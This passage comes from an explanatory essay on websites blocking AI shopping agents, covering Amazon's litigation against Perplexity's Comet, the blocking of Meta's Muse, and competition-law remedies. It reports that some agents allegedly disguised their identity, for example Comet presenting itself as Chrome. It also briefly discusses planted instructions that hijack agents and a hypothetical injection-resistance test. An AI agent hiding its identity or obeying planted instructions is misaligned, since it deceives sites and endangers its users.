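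The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly. The CFAA means the same thing in civil and criminal cases, so Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's systems.

Finally, the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, and its cybersecurity concerns didn't persuade the judges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The ruling shows that a gatekeeper needs specific evidence when it asks a court to exclude a competitor on security grounds. Shopping agents may still be unsafe, since the court was judging the evidence at an early stage of the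 case.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to build agents that are harder to recognise. Cooley notes that a developer may still be liable if it exercises more control over its agent or if its own servers contact the website. WSGR Data Advisor accordingly advises developers to avoid such direct connections. But agents on the developer's servers, which now carry the greater legal risk, are easier for a shop to recognise and stop than agents in the user's browser, which are the hardest to tell apart from the user.

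### What the ruling leaves sites free to do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by what Perplexity's own servers did. Proof that those servers had contacted Amazon's would undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests. The main dispute was still undecided in early November.

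The Ninth Circuit rejected one kind of claim against one developer, but it didn't require Amazon to admit Comet. A footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court didn't decide whether the visits were authorised, because its finding that Perplexity hadn't accessed anything made that unnecessary.

Terms of service bind the customers who accepted them, so a shop can warn a customer who uses a forbidden agent or close their account. X, the social network, has threatened to ban users who experiment with OpenClaw-style automated access, according to Pattison and colleagues. A shop has a harder time taking legal action against the agent's developer. It could argue that the developer induced the shop's customers to break their contracts, or bypassed a technical lock in breach of copyright law, but the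 Ninth Circuit did not decide whether these theories hold.

The ruling may have left users more exposed to lawsuits. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users, since the court said that they were the ones who accessed its computers. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, even though, as he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software. That suggests Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

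Sites can also block agents by technical means. CPI's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn’t a Hacker* (2026) reports that the law firm Ropes & Gray recommends bot detection, rate limits and logins for sensitive data. But a determined developer got past Amazon's August 2025 barrier in less than a day.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon and Meta do business with each other, but Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

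Constantin lists several reasons Amazon gave. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and that Meta had never said it would visit the store. It also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' passwords, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without considering their shopping history.

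In the same month, Cloudflare made a broader change and began blocking AI agents by default on pages that carry ads, while still admitting search crawlers, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that a page is meant for people. An agent comparing washing machines could therefore lose access to a review site because of its ads, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

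By mid-October the blocking had spread to banks and travel. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, lists JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab, Yelp and Delta among the companies involved. Their reasons differ considerably:

| Company | What it refuses | Reason | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents in customers' accounts | Agents share login details and read the screen to move money | Security |
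| Charles Schwab | Agents in customers' accounts | Security concerns | Security |
| Amazon | Meta's Muse | Hidden identity, stored passwords, lost personalisation | Security and commercial |
| Yelp | Agents that haven't paid | It sells access through its data licensing programme | Commercial |
| eBay | Buying agents it hasn't authorised | Control over automated purchases | Commercial |
| Cloudflare, by default | Agents on pages with advertising | The pages are for people | Commercial |
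| Delta | Bookings by agents | It has no booking connection for outside agents | Unclear |

JPMorgan gives the most specific explanation. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents use shared credentials and read information off the screen to transfer money, and called these methods dangerous. He also warned that customers who hand over their login details could be liable for what the agent does, according to InternetUA. A bank could worry about this even if it didn't mind competition, since an unwanted transfer is much harder to put right than an unwanted grocery order.

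Cost is a legitimate reason to restrict agents, although none of these companies gave it as their main reason. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms told them an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person doing the same task. If that is right and 1% of a shop's customers switch to agents, the shop's traffic would rise by 19% (99 + 20 = 119 requests for every 100 before). But most of the AI traffic that burdens websites comes from other sources. Programs collecting training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025, according to Cloudflare data that Pattison and colleagues cite. A site owner who wants to reduce server costs should limit those programs first.

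Some blocks are accidents. Muse ran into checks at Walmart, although Walmart is one of Meta's partners and said it hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse. Users have also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. Neely suggests that some agents are setting off systems built to stop scrapers and fraud. A large partner like Meta can phone someone at Walmart, but an accidental block can hurt a small developer as much as a deliberate block, and may last longer because nobody at the site knows about it.

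Neely offers two explanations for the deliberate blocks. They could be a bargaining tactic, in which case most sites will eventually admit agents for a fee, or the web could be splitting into sites that accept agents and sites that don't. *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026) reports that Yelp admits only the agents that pay, which fits the first explanation.

Most of these rules also exclude agents that have done nothing wrong, which makes misbehaving agents harder to police. Amazon complains that Muse hides its identity, but an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so such rules give developers a reason not to sign their agents' requests.

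### The case for admitting agents

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for how sites and agents should treat each other.

**Delegation** means that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a patient's representative, who uses the patient's authority and needs no separate right. They anticipate the objection that a website may forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for the service, while an agent would not have.

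Both sites and agents should be transparent. Sites should disclose what access they allow agents, what they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and show that somebody authorised them. On sites where people can browse anonymously, agents could do this without naming that person.

**Proportional restriction** limits what a site may do about a risk. The site needs evidence of the risk, from actual incidents or safety tests. The restriction must help, be the mildest one that works, and do no more harm than good.

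Under the third principle, a site could restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy, control server costs or stop conduct that would also be illegal for the user. It could also reserve a support group for humans. In March 2026 Wikipedia volunteers banned TomWikiAssist, an agent that was creating and editing pages. Pattison and colleagues consider that ban legitimate, but they reject restrictions that lock in customers' data or protect a site from competition.

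They are also doubtful about blocking agents to protect advertising revenue. They argue that the law lets people use ad blockers and that an agent that ignores advertisements has the same effect. But a newspaper may refuse to show its articles until the reader turns the ad blocker off, so the legality of ad blockers doesn't show that a site has to serve visitors who use them. The argument is stronger against a large shop that sells goods as well as advertising, because the shop still makes a sale when an agent buys something.

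One of the paper's authors works at Imbue, an AI company, and the paper's principles would benefit agent developers, though they would also impose duties on them. Perplexity's case for Comet relies on something like the delegation principle, but Amazon says Comet presented itself as Chrome, which would break the transparency principle.

### Why sites object

Websites have three main replies. On security, a site often can't tell a careful agent from a careless one, and a customer's permission doesn't make the agent safer. The customer may not know that a planted instruction can hijack the agent.

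A site may be liable for an agent's mistake. For example, an airline might have to pay when a customer disputes a booking that an agent got wrong. Proportional restriction would let the airline act on evidence that an agent causes frequent disputes, but the airline would have to go through those disputes, or commission tests, before it could refuse the agent.

The third reply is about property, since a company that built a shop may want to choose which businesses operate inside it. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law has long protected screen readers, which also stand between a user and a website. They add that large platforms like to describe themselves as neutral marketplaces to avoid liability for their users' behaviour, and that claiming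 neutrality should carry obligations.

Amazon's restaurant comparison works for a small business with limited capacity, but it is less convincing for a marketplace that many sellers and shoppers can't easily leave. The case for requiring sites to admit agents is therefore strongest when people depend on the site, and weak for an independent shop whose customers have many alternatives.

### Agents as the next gatekeepers

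*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt both sides' claims to speak for the user. The paper defines a superplatform as a platform, such as Google Search or Amazon, that serves as the main entrance to many other companies' information or products. A superplatform earns money by deciding what visitors see and selling the best positions. Google's advertising revenue was $264 billion in 2024. An agent that goes directly to the cheapest suitable product bypasses the positions for sale.

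Lin and colleagues consider how a superplatform could respond. It could build its own agent, but an Amazon agent that only shops at Amazon can't plan a trip with a flight, a hotel and a taxi. It could charge for access through its API, but that doesn't stop an agent that clicks through ordinary pages. They conclude that the platform might then try to sabotage agents, for example by designing pages that make an agent scroll pointlessly or steer it towards a promoted product without human visitors noticing.

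This is a forecast. Lin and colleagues don't show that any platform has done it, and they don't recommend it. But the experiments they cite show that it could work. In one, misleading pop-up windows significantly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. Covert sabotage would be worse for users than an open block, because users would blame the agent for a fault the website caused.

But the agent's maker gains the power that the platform loses. An agent collects, filters and ranks options before its user sees any. Lin and colleagues expect advertisers to start paying agent companies for better placement. Shoppers would then get a sponsored ranking from the agent instead of the platform, and might find it harder to tell which results were sponsored.

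Both sides in the dispute over Comet have commercial interests. According to FindLaw, Perplexity said Amazon worried more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security. Amazon denied this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience". Perplexity's own warning to the court was about its lead in a new market. A regulator would do better to examine the particular restriction, because asking which company cares more about users can't settle such a dispute.

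### What competition law can do

American law offers little help to developers whose agents are rejected. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on that ruling whenever they refuse an agent, and they think ordinary antitrust claims would usually fail.

They see more hope where a company changes its product purely to shut out a rival. In a 1998 case, the medical company C.R. Bard had redesigned a biopsy device so that other companies' needles no longer worked in it, without making the device any better. A shop would be doing something similar if it rearranged its checkout so that only its own agent could use it. A court could ask whether the change made business sense apart from the harm to competitors. But a shop can nearly always cite fraud as a reason for the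 change, and some of its evidence will be genuine.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, can also act against deception. Pattison and colleagues argue that if a site advertises full access to its subscribers but secretly slows down their agents, it may be misleading them about something that affects their decision to pay. This wouldn't stop the site from blocking agents openly. Congress could go further. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, whose full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer".

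The European Union has rules written for this kind of conflict. The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, which it also calls "gatekeepers", and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. It covers Google's search engine, Chrome, Apple's App Store and Amazon's marketplace, among other services. Three of its duties matter here:

- A search engine or marketplace may not rank its owner's products above similar ones from competitors.
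- The owner of a phone's operating system has to allow outside apps and app stores. It may take security measures against them, but only if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate, and the owner can justify them.
- A platform has to give users their own data, free of charge and continuously, and must also give it to another company that the user has authorised.

The second duty comes closest to a legal test of whether a safety reason is just an excuse, because the platform has to justify its measure. The third could let a European shopper's agent obtain the shopper's Amazon order history, but it doesn't clearly give the agent a right to log in and buy things, so the outcome of a European version of the Comet dispute would still be uncertain.

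The European Commission enforces the Act, and its most relevant case concerns search. In November 2025 it opened an inquiry, which it aimed to finish within 12 months, into Google's rule against using a respected site's reputation to promote outsiders' pages. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers for carrying material from commercial partners, a common and lawful way for them to earn money. Google defended the rule as protection against spam. Blocking agents raises the same problem, because a rule against a real abuse may also weaken companies that compete with the gatekeeper for advertising.

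In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator write rules for Google alone. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, have an effective process for handling complaints about ranking, and let publishers keep their articles out of its AI summaries. The complaints process would help owners of sites that Google's software has demoted, since they can't use Google's reconsideration requests.

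Neither system was designed mainly for agents. Both also cover only the largest companies, so they wouldn't help an agent that Delta or Yelp refused.

### Telling a safety block from a commercial one

Since a gatekeeper's motives are hard to prove, a regulator or an independent reviewer should look at how the block works. Five questions help:

1. What harm has the agent caused, or what harm have tests shown that it could cause? A general fear of AI is not enough.
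2. Does the gatekeeper apply the same rule to its own agent and to its partners' agents?
3. What could the developer change to regain access? A real safety rule should have an answer.
4. Would a narrower limit work, such as a confirmation step at the checkout?
5. Can the developer pay to get in without changing anything? A fee can cover the cost of extra traffic, but it doesn't make an unsafe agent safe.

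Tests can often show whether a gatekeeper is applying a rule for safety. Suppose a browser maker bars a competitor because its agent obeys more than 1% of planted instructions. An independent tester tries 2,000 such instructions on each company's agent. The competitor's agent obeys 30 (1.5%) and the browser maker's obeys 40 (2%). If the browser maker still allows its own agent, it isn't applying the rule for safety.

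JPMorgan's block does fairly well on these questions. Sharing login details is a recognised danger, and a developer could remove it by using a secure connection that doesn't need the customer's password. The bank's position would look much weaker if it refused to offer such a connection, or offered it only to its own agent. Yelp fails the fifth question, but it is openly selling access and doesn't claim to be protecting anybody. That is an ordinary business decision unless Yelp is so dominant that competition law applies.

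Amazon has both kinds of motive for blocking Muse. Hidden identity and stored passwords are real security concerns, and Meta could fix both. But Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, so it apparently wouldn't accept Muse even with those fixes. Its objection about personalisation is unrelated to security. The second question depends on how Amazon's own Buy for Me behaves on other companies' sites, including whether it identifies itself and leaves when a site refuses it.

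A reviewer could uphold only part of a block like this. It could let Amazon require Muse to identify itself and to log in without storing a password, but make Amazon admit any agent that complies. No US regulator clearly has the power to order that.
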